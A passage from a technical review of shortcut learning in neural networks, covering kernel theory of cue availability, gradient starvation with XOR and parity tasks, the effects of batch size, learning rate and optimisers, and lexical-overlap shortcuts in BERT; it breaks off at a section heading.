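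More data did not always help. Another experiment combined one cue that was always right with five easy cues, each with a predictivity of 0.6. If the easy cues err independently, a majority vote among them is right only 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both the MLPs and the transformers reached about 99.9% accuracy in training. But when the easy cues were 4 or 6 bits long, neither learned to use the perfect cue if it was 10 bits or longer, so they must have fitted many training examples individually. When Paren supplied fresh examples at every step, which made this impossible, the MLPs improved but the transformers often did worse, and sometimes learned almost nothing.

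### What the kernel theory predicts

The experiments show that availability matters, but not why nonlinear networks respond to it more than linear ones. Hermann and colleagues approach this with the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation to the training of a very wide network. When a network has a great many weights, each one needs to move only slightly to fit the data. For a small move away from the starting weights θ₀, the output is approximately

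f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. If the gradients stay fixed during training, the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are these gradients. The kernel is the product of the gradients for two inputs,

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

and a training step on x′ changes the output for x in proportion to it.

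Every kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the data that training fits separately, each at its own speed. With squared-error loss, the error remaining in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If one pattern has four times the eigenvalue of another, its error falls to a sixteenth of its initial value in the time the other's error halves. This analysis is simple because the gradients are frozen, so, as Li and colleagues point out, the kernel cannot describe how a network's features change during training.

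Hermann and colleagues apply the kernel to a network with one hidden layer and the Gaussian data, and ask how the learned function would change if each cue were rescaled. They compute the alignment between the original function and the rescaled one, then take its derivative with respect to each cue's scale. If the derivative for one cue is larger, the function is more sensitive to that cue. They call a network biased towards availability if it is more sensitive to the more amplified cue.

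In a linear network, the two sensitivities are equal no matter how much each cue is amplified. This is because the kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, so rescaling a cue multiplies the whole function by a constant, which doesn't affect the measure.

For a ReLU network the kernel has two such eigenfunctions, so rescaling can change the balance between them. The sensitivities are still equal for the first eight derivatives. They differ at the ninth, and the difference is

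(5670 / ‖Aμ‖¹⁸) (a_s a_c μ_s μ_c)⁸ (a_s²μ_s² − a_c²μ_c²),

where a_s and a_c are the amplifications and ‖Aμ‖² = a_s²μ_s² + a_c²μ_c². Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the sign depends only on the last bracket. If the shortcut is the more amplified cue, the bias favours it when a_sμ_s > a_cμ_c, which means

a_s/a_c > μ_c/μ_s.

When the intended cue has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85, the threshold is 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24. If the ratio of the shortcut's scale to the intended cue's scale is above 1.24, the bias favours the shortcut. If the ratio is between 1 and 1.24, the bias favours the intended cue, because its greater predictivity outweighs the shortcut's advantage in scale. The table gives the threshold for other shortcuts when the intended cue has a predictivity of 0.9.

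| Predictivity of the shortcut | Mean μ_s | Threshold for a_s/a_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.06 |

On this account, modest amplification should be enough to change which cue the classifier learns, and the ratio of 64 in the experiments is far more than needed.

The condition gives the direction of the bias but not its size. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the full expression falls from about 4 at an amplification ratio of 2 to about 0.0000000001 at a ratio of 64, but the measured bias in the circle-and-square experiment grew with the ratio. A ninth derivative describes the response to tiny changes of scale, so there is no reason to expect its value to track how a network classifies conflict examples.

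### How far to trust the theorems

The derivation relies on a very wide network with frozen gradients. It also approximates the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic one, keeps only the quadratic kernel's eigenfunctions, and treats the examples in each class as clustered very tightly around the class mean.

The theory assumes tight clusters, but a cue with a predictivity of 0.9 has values spread out enough to have the wrong sign one time in ten. If the spread shrinks towards zero while the means stay fixed, both cues become perfectly predictive, and the link between μ and predictivity no longer holds. Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting kernel models to 50 simulated examples per class or in total, with both the quadratic and the exact ReLU kernel, and the direction of the bias matched the theory. But the simulated spread was 0.01 and the smallest class mean was 0.1,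 so even the weaker cue lay ten standard deviations from the boundary. The check therefore supports the quadratic kernel but does not test overlapping classes like those in the experiments.

The result for linear networks needs even more care. By the theorem's own formula, the function that a linear network learns from tight clusters is proportional to

a_s²μ_s z_s + a_c²μ_c z_c.

At an amplification ratio of 64 and the usual predictivities, the network gives the shortcut about 3,300 times as much weight as the intended cue. When the two cues conflict and both take their typical values, the network follows the shortcut. It counts as unbiased under the theorem only because the theorem's sensitivity measure cannot detect this reliance on the shortcut.

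The spread of the data can explain why the trained linear networks nevertheless had little bias. When the classes overlap, a single linear rule minimises the squared error, and rescaling a cue does not change its predictions. When the clusters are tight, many linear rules fit the training set perfectly, just as the language rule and the content rule both fit the Spanish code and English prose. Gradient descent from small starting weights then finds a rule that relies more on the larger cue, because the larger cue needs a smaller weight to produce the same output.

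Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show a related effect, in which even linear models learn a shortcut when they could use a cue that is always right. The shortcut was amplified and was right for most of the training examples. The models used it for the examples it fitted and memorised the rest. The researchers attribute this to a preference for the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the training examples and the boundary between classes. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, tends towards such a boundary, and an amplified cue provides more distance for the same size of weight.

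### Shortcuts as the patterns learned fastest

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of tight clusters. They also study a different advantage of the shortcut, which is that most training examples fit it. In Waterbirds, for example, landbirds on land form a large cluster and landbirds on water a small one. They model the data as a mixture of clusters, where cluster k has a share π_k of the examples, a centre μ_k and a variance σ_k².

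For a linear network, the directions that point towards large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Speed alone would not matter if the smaller clusters caught up by the end of training. Lim and colleagues show that they do not. When the centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

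where V is the average variance, Σπ_iσ_i². If V is zero, the shares cancel and every cluster has the same influence for its distance from the origin. Otherwise the larger cluster has more. The table works this out for centres at distance 1, with one cluster that holds 47.5% of the examples and another that holds 2.5%. These are the shares in a balanced two-class problem where the shortcut is right 95% of the time.

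| Average variance V | Weight for the large cluster | Weight for the small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

When clusters are tight, the proportion of exceptions does not affect the final rule, so a theory that assumes tight clusters will miss the bias this proportion can cause, even in a linear network. The formula describes the best linear fit under squared error, so it does not rely on the kernel approximation's assumption that gradients stay fixed during training.

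Puli and colleagues explain shortcut learning by a preference for wide margins. Lim and colleagues considered what happens when training penalises large outputs, which removes the incentive to widen the margin. Under squared error, the penalty leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged. Under cross-entropy, a strong penalty moves the rule towards the squared-error solution, which still favours the large clusters. The preference for wide margins may therefore contribute to shortcut learning, but it cannot be the only cause.

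They also propose a way to measure availability in real data, where nobody can set an amplification ratio. Take any rule for labelling the training images, and write its labels as a list g of −1s and +1s. Its availability is

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where K holds the kernel's value for every pair of images and ‖K‖ is the overall size of its entries. The score is high when the labels line up with the patterns that the network learns fastest. For handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut, the score of the patch rule rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. This agrees with the effect of size in the circle-and-square images.

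The evidence from photographs is weaker. Lim and colleagues first tested a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on the Waterbirds test pictures. It labelled 93% of waterbirds on water as "waterbird", but only 47% of waterbirds on land and 24% of landbirds on water. So they defined the shortcut rule as "waterbird only if the bird is a waterbird and the background is water", a conjunction of the two cues like the rule that labels only Spanish code as "code". Because they chose the rule to match the network's predictions, it is unsurprising that it matched them slightly better than the true labels did, at about 83% against 82%.

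The shortcut rule also had a higher availability score, but only by about 0.02, and the two sets of labels differ on just 1.3% of the training images. Each score comes from 500 images, so the difference between the scores depends on about six or seven of them. In one of the three training set-ups, the variation between runs was larger than the difference in scores.

Pretraining had a clearer effect. In a set of pictures where most cats were dark and most dogs were light, a ResNet-18 with random initial weights relied more on colour, and the colour-based rule had the higher availability. After pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many pictures of cats and dogs, the true labels were more available and the network relied more on them. Availability thus depends on the starting network as well as the cue, and a cue that is hard for an untrained network may be easy for one that already recognises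 it.

The availability score can fail to predict which cue a network learns. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on Waterbirds pictures after shrinking the birds by 40%. On the test pictures, the network's answers came closest to a rule that used only the background, even though that rule had a lower availability score than the true labels.

The reason was a further shortcut, which was to call every picture a landbird. About 78% of the training pictures show landbirds, so this answer is right 78% of the time, and early in training the network gave it for every picture. The true labels match this constant answer more often than the background rule does, so their availability score rose even though the network had learned nothing about birds. Later the network switched to the background, which was right for 95% of the training pictures and ended up deciding most of its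 answers. The score was based on what a network learns fastest, so it picked out the majority label and missed the background.

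## A simple cue against an XOR rule during training

Kernel theory assumes a network's features stay fixed during training, so it cannot show how learning one cue changes the learning of another. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow the weights of a two-layer network from their random starting values through training. Their data pair a linear shortcut with an XOR rule, as Hermann and Lampinen's bit strings did, but here the XOR rule always gives the correct label.

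Each example is a list of d inputs, and each input is −1 or +1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂,

which is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match. The third input, x₃, equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of conflict examples. The remaining inputs are random noise. At λ = 0.1, the XOR rule has a predictivity of 1 and the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.9.

The network has p hidden ReLU units. Unit j has a list of input weights w_j and an output weight a_j, and the network computes

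f(x) = (1/p) Σ a_j max(0, w_j · x).

The value of f is the log-odds in nats, and its sign is the network's answer. Training uses the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy). Each step draws fresh examples, so the network cannot memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, as networks with small training sets can.

### Why the shortcut starts ahead

The shortcut's correlation with the label is

E[y x₃] = (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ,

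or 0.8 at λ = 0.1. For the first XOR input, the correlation is E[y x₁] = −E[x₁²x₂] = −E[x₂] = 0, and the same holds for x₂.

While the network's outputs are still close to zero, a training step with learning rate η changes a unit's weight on input i by about

η a E[y xᵢ · on(x)],

where on(x) is 1 if the unit is active on that example and 0 otherwise. A unit is active on about half of all examples, so its weight on x₃ changes by about 0.4ηa at λ = 0.1. For x₁, the expectation is −E[x₂ · on(x)], which differs from zero only as far as x₂ affects whether the unit is active. At the start x₂ is one of d inputs with weights of similar size, so it rarely decides this. LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the initial push towards the XOR rule is smaller than the push towards x₃ by a factor of about √d, leaving aside logarithmic terms. With 100 inputs, that is a factor of about ten.

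A unit with a positive output weight helps the shortcut only if its weight on x₃ is also positive. About half the units start with the wrong sign, and training quickly corrects these first. Once the signs match, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially, because a larger output weight speeds up its growth and vice versa. After roughly log log(d)/η steps, the network's prediction matches the sign of x₃ on almost every input.

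The XOR weights also grow exponentially in this period. Nothing is suppressing them yet, but they have to grow by much more. Suppression starts when the network becomes confident and lasts for most of the training run.

### Gradient starvation

An example's margin is m = y f(x), which is positive when the network's answer is right. Under logistic loss, the example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ).

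| Margin | Gradient factor |
|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 |
| −2.2 | 0.900 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.018 |

If the shortcut alone gives an example a margin of 4, that example changes every weight about 28 times less than it did at the start of training, including the weights the network would need for the XOR rule.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in which frequent features deprive rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) illustrated it in *Gradient Starvation* with two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line separated the groups, a two-layer network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the groups slightly apart, the horizontal coordinate alone was enough to bring the training loss close to zero, and the network ignored the vertical one.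 Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty on large outputs did, which fits the explanation because the penalty stops the margins from growing so large.

They also give a formal definition. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

Here z₂* is the final response and s₁ is a singular value that measures how strongly the network's gradients vary along feature 1. s₁ is unrelated to the feature strengths that researchers fit to comparison results. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, but their proof covers only frozen gradients.

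LaBonte and Muthukumar's case adds exceptions, which limit the starvation. Once the network follows x₃, it has a margin of about +m on examples where x₃ is right and −m on conflict examples. The weight on x₃ stops growing when the pulls from the two groups cancel:

(1 − λ)/(1 + eᵐ) = λ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), or m = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

At λ = 0.1 this gives 2.2 nats, the evidence that a cue with a predictivity of 0.9 provides. The XOR rule is right on both the common and the conflict examples, so their pulls on it add up instead of cancelling. The common examples contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the conflict examples, which are a tenth of the data, contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total is 0.18, or 36% of the 0.5 available at the start. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general factor, 4λ(1 − λ), for the part of a network that has not yet learned either cue.

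The XOR rule becomes harder to learn in units that have learned the shortcut. The large weight on x₃ mostly determines whether such a unit is active, so x₁ and x₂ determine it even less often than before.

### What the theorem covers

LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem concerns a run of about log(d)/η steps, roughly the length in which the same kind of network learns XOR when x₃ is absent. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for a suitable constant C, the network ends such a run with

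- accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) on examples where x₃ is right, and
- accuracy of at most d^(−C) on conflict examples.

As d grows, the network approaches perfect accuracy on the common examples and gets nearly every conflict example wrong.

The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, meaning that λ log d tends to zero as the inputs get longer. The last stage of the proof needs this condition because the weight on x₃ has to keep growing until the margin m reaches about log log d. The weight grows only while e⁻ᵐ exceeds λ, and e⁻ᵐ is about 1/log d at that margin.

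The share of conflict examples must therefore approach zero as d grows, but their number can still increase. An exception rate of 1/(log d)², which is about 0.5% for d = 1,000,000 inputs, satisfies the condition. The theorem also assumes batches of far more than d(log d)⁶ examples, so at this exception rate the number of conflict examples in each batch grows without limit, and the network still fails on them.

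The proof applies to two-layer networks with binary inputs, one shortcut and a small learning rate. It covers a training run of a particular length, so it does not show that the network would never learn XOR if training continued.

### When exceptions stay at a constant rate

The evidence on training with a constant exception rate is preliminary. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated small networks with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and 5,000 fresh examples per step. When exceptions were common enough, the weight on x₃ overshot its balancing point and then shrank. Several units learned the XOR rule around step 500, after about 2.5 million examples. In runs with 50 hidden units and enough exceptions, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

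They also analyse an idealised network with a single representative unit. If x₃ has already reached its balancing point and the XOR weight starts at a small value w₀, the XOR weight grows exponentially and overtakes the weight on x₃ after a time

τ = ln(√m / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)m), where m = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

Here τ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The values in the table are for a learning rate of 0.05 and w₀ = 0.001, which is about the typical starting value in the simulations.

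| Exception rate λ | Margin at which x₃ stops growing | Gradient factor 4λ(1 − λ) | Steps until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 36% | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 4% | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.4% | 11,400 |

These counts leave out the time x₃ takes to reach its balancing point and the effects real units have on one another, so the ratios between rows mean more than the counts. On this account, the theorem and the simulations are compatible. XOR keeps growing as long as there are exceptions, but when exceptions are rare enough, it does not catch up within the run the theorem covers. With no exceptions, as in the set of Spanish code and English prose, x₃ would have no balancing point and its margin would keep increasing.

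### Longer rules and partial clues

Qiu and colleagues had earlier studied longer rules in experiments, again with fresh examples throughout. In one comparison, the shortcut was the parity of 4 bits and the intended cue was the parity of 10 others. By their analysis, adding two bits to a parity rule divides its initial gradient by roughly the total number of inputs, so the shorter rule starts with a much larger gradient.

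The network learned the shortcut first and the intended cue later. Simpler shortcuts and rarer exceptions both lengthened the delay, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended cue caused one. Learning time changed little with the exception rate until the rate fell below a threshold, then rose sharply. The factor 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the exception rate, has roughly this shape, falling from 96% at an exception rate of 40% to 75% at 25%, 36% at 10% and 4% at 1%. Even at 1%, the network eventually learned the intended cue perfectly.

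Parity is an extreme case, because no part of the rule is any use without the rest. Qiu and colleagues also tested staircase functions, which add up terms of increasing length,

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … ,

and give the label +1 if the sum is at least zero. Here each term is a partial clue. In a staircase with 14 terms, the first input alone has a correlation of about 0.21 with the label. The shortcut in this experiment was a 7-term staircase that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and its first input has a correlation of 0.25. With such similar starting gradients, it makes sense that the network learned both cues at the same time instead of one after the other. How complex the full rule is may therefore matter less than whether some simple part of it already helps.

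In both kinds of task, the trained network had split into separate subnetworks. Some units put their largest weights on the shortcut's bits, while others gradually concentrated on the intended cue's bits. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same split in their simulations. For images, Qiu and colleagues fitted a separate last layer to each cue and found that very few units had large weights in both layers. This separation helps explain why retraining the last layer often works, although Le and colleagues found units that responded to both cues in their skin-lesion networks.

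The network usually kept the shortcut after it had learned the intended cue. At an exception rate of about 40% the shortcut faded, but when exceptions were rarer it remained easy to decode, even with a penalty on the weights. The loss itself favours keeping it. Suppose the intended cue contributes a margin c and the shortcut adds or subtracts s. The average loss is then

(1 − λ) ln(1 + e^(−c−s)) + λ ln(1 + e^(−c+s)).

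When c is zero, the best value of s is ln((1 − λ)/λ), or 2.2 at λ = 0.1. When c is large, the best value is half that, or 1.1. Minimising Qiu and colleagues' loss gives this result for any large finite c, although they write that s falls to zero as c grows without limit. By then the shortcut no longer changes the answers, because c outweighs s, but it could matter again on inputs where the intended cue is faint.

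### Does noise from small batches help?

Li and colleagues are more hopeful about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. In their theory, gradient descent on the full training set favours the shortcut, while small batches favour the intended cue. They also trained networks on coloured digits, where the intended cue was whether the digit was at least 5 and the shortcut was its colour. The networks learned colour first and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced their reliance on colour. Adding noise to the images increased it, so the benefit of small batches does not extend to every kind of noise.

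LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD learns the shortcut first and that it can suppress the intended cue. The two theories make different assumptions, which may explain why they seem to conflict.

| | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Separate subnetworks for the two cues already exist |
| Loss | Logistic | Squared error |
| Batches | So large that sampling noise is negligible | Full training set compared with small batches |
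| Method | Bounds on the growth of each weight | A game in which each example "plays" one of the two cues |

The difference in loss function probably matters least. Under squared error, an example's pull is proportional to 1 − m. With 10% exceptions, the shortcut settles at an output of 0.8, which leaves a pull of 0.2 on common examples and 1.8 on conflict examples. The combined pull on the XOR rule falls from 1 at the start to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.36, so 36% of the initial pull remains, as under logistic loss.

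Batch size matters more. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof uses batches large enough to keep each training step close to the average over all possible data, so their result doesn't cover the noise of small batches.

The most important difference is that Li and colleagues assume a subnetwork for the intended cue has already formed and ask which subnetwork training then improves, whereas in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem the shortcut prevents that subnetwork from forming. Li and colleagues also assume the game's rules for how examples switch between cues, including random switches at a fixed rate, instead of deriving them from the network's weights. Their theory could still describe the later part of a run with a constant exception rate, when both subnetworks exist. The experiments with coloured digits are better evidence than the game for the effect of batch size, though the intended cue in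 them is fairly easy.

### Large learning rates

A high learning rate can also reduce reliance on shortcuts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Qiu and colleagues' parity data with 10% exceptions. The networks' accuracy on test data where the shortcut was useless rose with the learning rate. The same pattern appeared in several sets of altered images and in a transformer trained on celebrity portraits. On one of the image sets, high learning rates did at least as well as changes to batch size, momentum and several penalties on a combination of accuracy, use of the intended cue and how far the network could be compressed.

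Their explanation is that a high learning rate makes the outputs grow quickly while the network still follows the shortcut, so it makes confident mistakes on conflict examples. The gradient factor then approaches 1 on those examples and shrinks on common ones. At an exception rate of 10%, conflict examples account for 10% of the summed gradient factors when all margins are zero, 50% at a margin of 2.2, and 86% at a margin of 4. Training therefore gives the exceptions more weight even though nobody has labelled them as exceptions.

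LaBonte and Muthukumar's equations also suggest that a higher learning rate reduces the weight on x₃, since that weight shrinks whenever the margin overshoots its balancing point, and larger steps should overshoot further. Their theorem assumes a small learning rate, so it does not cover this case. Barsbey and colleagues also found that test accuracy was closely correlated with the largest share of the loss that came from conflict examples at any point during training. That fits their explanation, but the learning rate changes many things at once, so the correlation does not establish the cause. In practice, the learning rate can only be raised so far before training fails.

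### Adam, Muon and momentum

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, might reduce the shortcut's head start. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides the average of each weight's recent gradients by their typical size, so a weight with a small but steady gradient can change as fast as one with a large gradient.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Rich and the Simple*, using one cluster of points on the left and two on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary that uses both coordinates does better. They prove that gradient descent learns the straight line. A simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns a bent boundary. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

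Their proof uses a linear loss, under which an example has the same weight in the gradient however large its margin is. The proof therefore isolates the effect of equalising the steps and leaves out gradient starvation. Gradient starvation may be why Adam did not help with Pezeshki and colleagues' crescents, where a single coordinate could classify every training point. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam learned the intended cue better on Boolean data, but there the intended cue was a staircase, which offers partial clues.

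*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared momentum SGD, Adam and Muon. Muon is a newer optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices so that different directions change by similar amounts. In the vote task, the label was the majority of 17 noisy signs, and a shortcut matched it about 90% of the time in training. In the pair task, the label was the product of two signs (an XOR rule), and the shortcut matched it about 65% of the time. The table gives accuracy on conflict examples.

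| Optimiser | Vote task | Pair task |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 35.7% | 81.7% |
| Adam | 38.3% | 72.3% |
| Muon | 24.7% | 83.4% |

Networks trained with Muon relied on the shortcut most in the vote task and least in the pair task, compared with those trained with other optimisers, so these results do not support a fixed ranking of optimisers. Reliance on the shortcut differed more between tasks than between optimisers, and the shortcut's reliability could explain much of the difference between tasks. When Zhang and Liu removed the shortcut from the vote task, the networks reached only about 80% accuracy, so the shortcut, which was right 90% of the time, was the better guide during training. In the pair task, the shortcut was much less reliable than the rule the networks learned, and an exception rate of 35% leaves 91% of the gradient for that rule.

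Adam's advantage also disappeared on parity without a shortcut. With 10 factors, SGD with momentum reached 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%, averaged over three runs. Muon did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so better tuning might improve its result.

Irrelevant inputs sometimes mattered more than the optimiser. In another task without a shortcut, 3,044 of the 3,124 inputs carried no information about the label, and all 20 optimiser configurations that Zhang and Liu tried stayed at about 50% accuracy on the hardest examples. When they froze the weights on the irrelevant inputs at their random starting values, accuracy on those examples rose to between 68% and 71% for the three main optimisers. Removing the irrelevant inputs only after training did not help. In the pair task, a similar freeze eliminated Muon's lead of 12 percentage points over SGD with momentum on the rarest pair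 of signs. Freezing these weights requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, and developers working with natural data usually do not know this.

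## Grammar against surface words in pretrained language models

In natural language inference, a classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second. BERT, an early transformer language model, reached about 84% accuracy on this task after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a collection of 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. But it predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer".

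McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, explained such errors by a shortcut called lexical overlap, which is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains every word of the second. They wrote templates that generate conflict examples, where the words overlap but the implication fails. BERT scored 39% on pairs like "the actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "the actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, as in the example of the lawyer and the judge. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a subset of the test set, but they did about equally well whether the implication held or not, so overlap probably didn't cause their errors.

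The shortcut usually works on the training data. Among the MultiNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted as full overlap, the implication holds in 2,158 and fails in 261, so overlap gives the right answer for 89% of them. The 261 exceptions make up about one in 1,500 training examples. Half of them have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a network could handle those with another shortcut and still rely on overlap for the rest.

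BERT seems to have had the information it needed, which makes its failure puzzling. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, cite earlier probes that recovered who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. Those probes tested BERT's general-purpose activations, not the classifier that failed. McCoy and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on a comparatively small data set removed the information, but they did not check with a probe.

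Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether a model uses the intended cue depends on how easy that cue is to extract compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples show the shortcut failing. They tested this with training sets of the following form.

| | Shortcut present | Shortcut absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended cue present** | Half of the initial training set, labelled 1 | Never in training |
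| **Intended cue absent** | Added at rates from 0% to 50%, labelled 0 | The other half, labelled 0 |

The intended cue always predicts the label correctly. The shortcut is also present in every example labelled 1, so the only evidence against it comes from the examples in the lower left cell, where the shortcut appears without the intended cue.

### Measuring ease of extraction in bits

Accuracy is a poor measure of how easy a cue is to extract, because a classifier may reach 99% on two cues but need far more examples for one of them. Lovering and colleagues instead used minimum description length, following Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same inputs, but only the sender knows the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

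The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression, at one bit per label if there are two classes. Both sides then train the same classifier on that block. The sender uses the classifier's probabilities to compress the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on through longer and longer blocks. With K classes, a first block of t₁ labels and a classifier p_i trained on the first i blocks, the total is

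L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of block i + 1 | inputs of block i + 1).

A label takes 0.014 bits to encode if the classifier gave it a probability of 99%, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. If a classifier learns the cue from the first few blocks, almost all the remaining labels take very few bits. A cue that takes thousands of examples to learn has a long description even if the classifier ends up perfect. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) also used description length to study the preferences of sequence-learning networks, because it shows whether a learner finds a regularity from few examples.

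To compare two cues, Lovering and colleagues divide one description length by the other:

relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended cue).

When the ratio is above 1, the intended cue is easier. The paper calls its classifiers probes, but it lets all the model's weights change while measuring description length. The ratio therefore compares how quickly fine-tuning learns each cue on its own. This makes it a more direct predictor of fine-tuning than a probe on fixed activations would be, but it also makes the results somewhat less surprising.

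### Sequences of numbers

In their synthetic task, a small recurrent network without pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, and the intended cue varied in difficulty. Each training set had 200,000 sequences.

| Intended cue | Shortcut (thousands of bits) | Intended cue (thousands of bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
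| It begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 176 | 0.002 |
| It has two equal neighbours anywhere | 0.37 | 242 | 0.001 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 398 | 0.001 |

The labels for two of the cues took more than 200,000 bits to encode, more than sending them uncompressed. Classifiers trained on the small early blocks had overfitted, and their confident mistakes added many bits.

When the intended cue was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 200 training sequences (0.1%) contained the shortcut, a 2, without a 1. When the intended cue was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even when a large part of the training set contained the shortcut without the match.

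For the harder cues, the networks learned to label sequences that had both cues, but failed when the intended cue appeared without a 2. This could happen because a rule that requires both cues fits every training example. The language experiments do not test for this failure, because Lovering and colleagues could not easily write sentences with the intended cue alone and so left them out. A perfect score there shows that a model no longer accepts the shortcut by itself, but not that it would accept the grammatical cue by itself.

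### Twenty pairs of grammatical and surface cues

For the language experiments, they trained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The intended cue was one of three rules:

- a verb agrees with its subject ("the girls are playing");
- words such as "ever" need a suitable context, usually a negation ("no girl ever played", but not "a girl ever played");
- a verb may lack its object only in certain constructions ("I know what you recognized", but not "I know that you recognized").

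The shortcuts included sentence length, tense, particular words, and whether a noun was singular. Variants of these combinations gave 20 pairs of cues. In some pairs, one cue took far more bits than the other. For BERT, one version of the missing-object rule took 443 bits and sentence length took 28, a shortcut-to-rule ratio of 0.06. In another pair, the same rule took 299 bits and a shortcut based on singular nouns took 3,421, a ratio of about 11.

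Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 2,000 sentences per pair, varying the rate of shortcut-only examples. They recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive examples found, exceeded 0.99. If their hypothesis is right, this rate should be lower when the ratio is higher. The rank correlation between the ratio and the rate was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), −0.67 for T5 (another pretrained transformer), and −0.50 for GPT-2.

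Language models do not always learn the surface cue when it correlates perfectly with the intended one. For some pairs with high ratios, the models learned the grammatical rule even at a rate of 0%, when no training example contradicted the shortcut. The two cues predicted the label equally well in those training sets, as language and content do in the Spanish code and English prose.

With only 20 pairs, the correlations are imprecise. If the pairs were independent, a 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to −0.9 for BERT and from about −0.3 to −0.9 for T5, but they are not fully independent because they share three grammatical rules. The values also depend on the measure. Replacing description length with the area under the validation loss curve weakened BERT's correlation to −0.64 and strengthened T5's to −0.81. In a later summary, Lovering and colleagues correlate the ratio with the average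 F-score across all rates, which gives 0.79 for BERT and 0.57 for T5 (positive, because a higher score is better). The direction is consistent among the pretrained models, but their ranking changes with the measure.

For RoBERTa, the shortcut's description length alone was about as good a predictor as the ratio, with a correlation of −0.73. For T5, it was a much weaker predictor than the ratio, with a correlation of only −0.27.

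### Why exceptions and ease trade off

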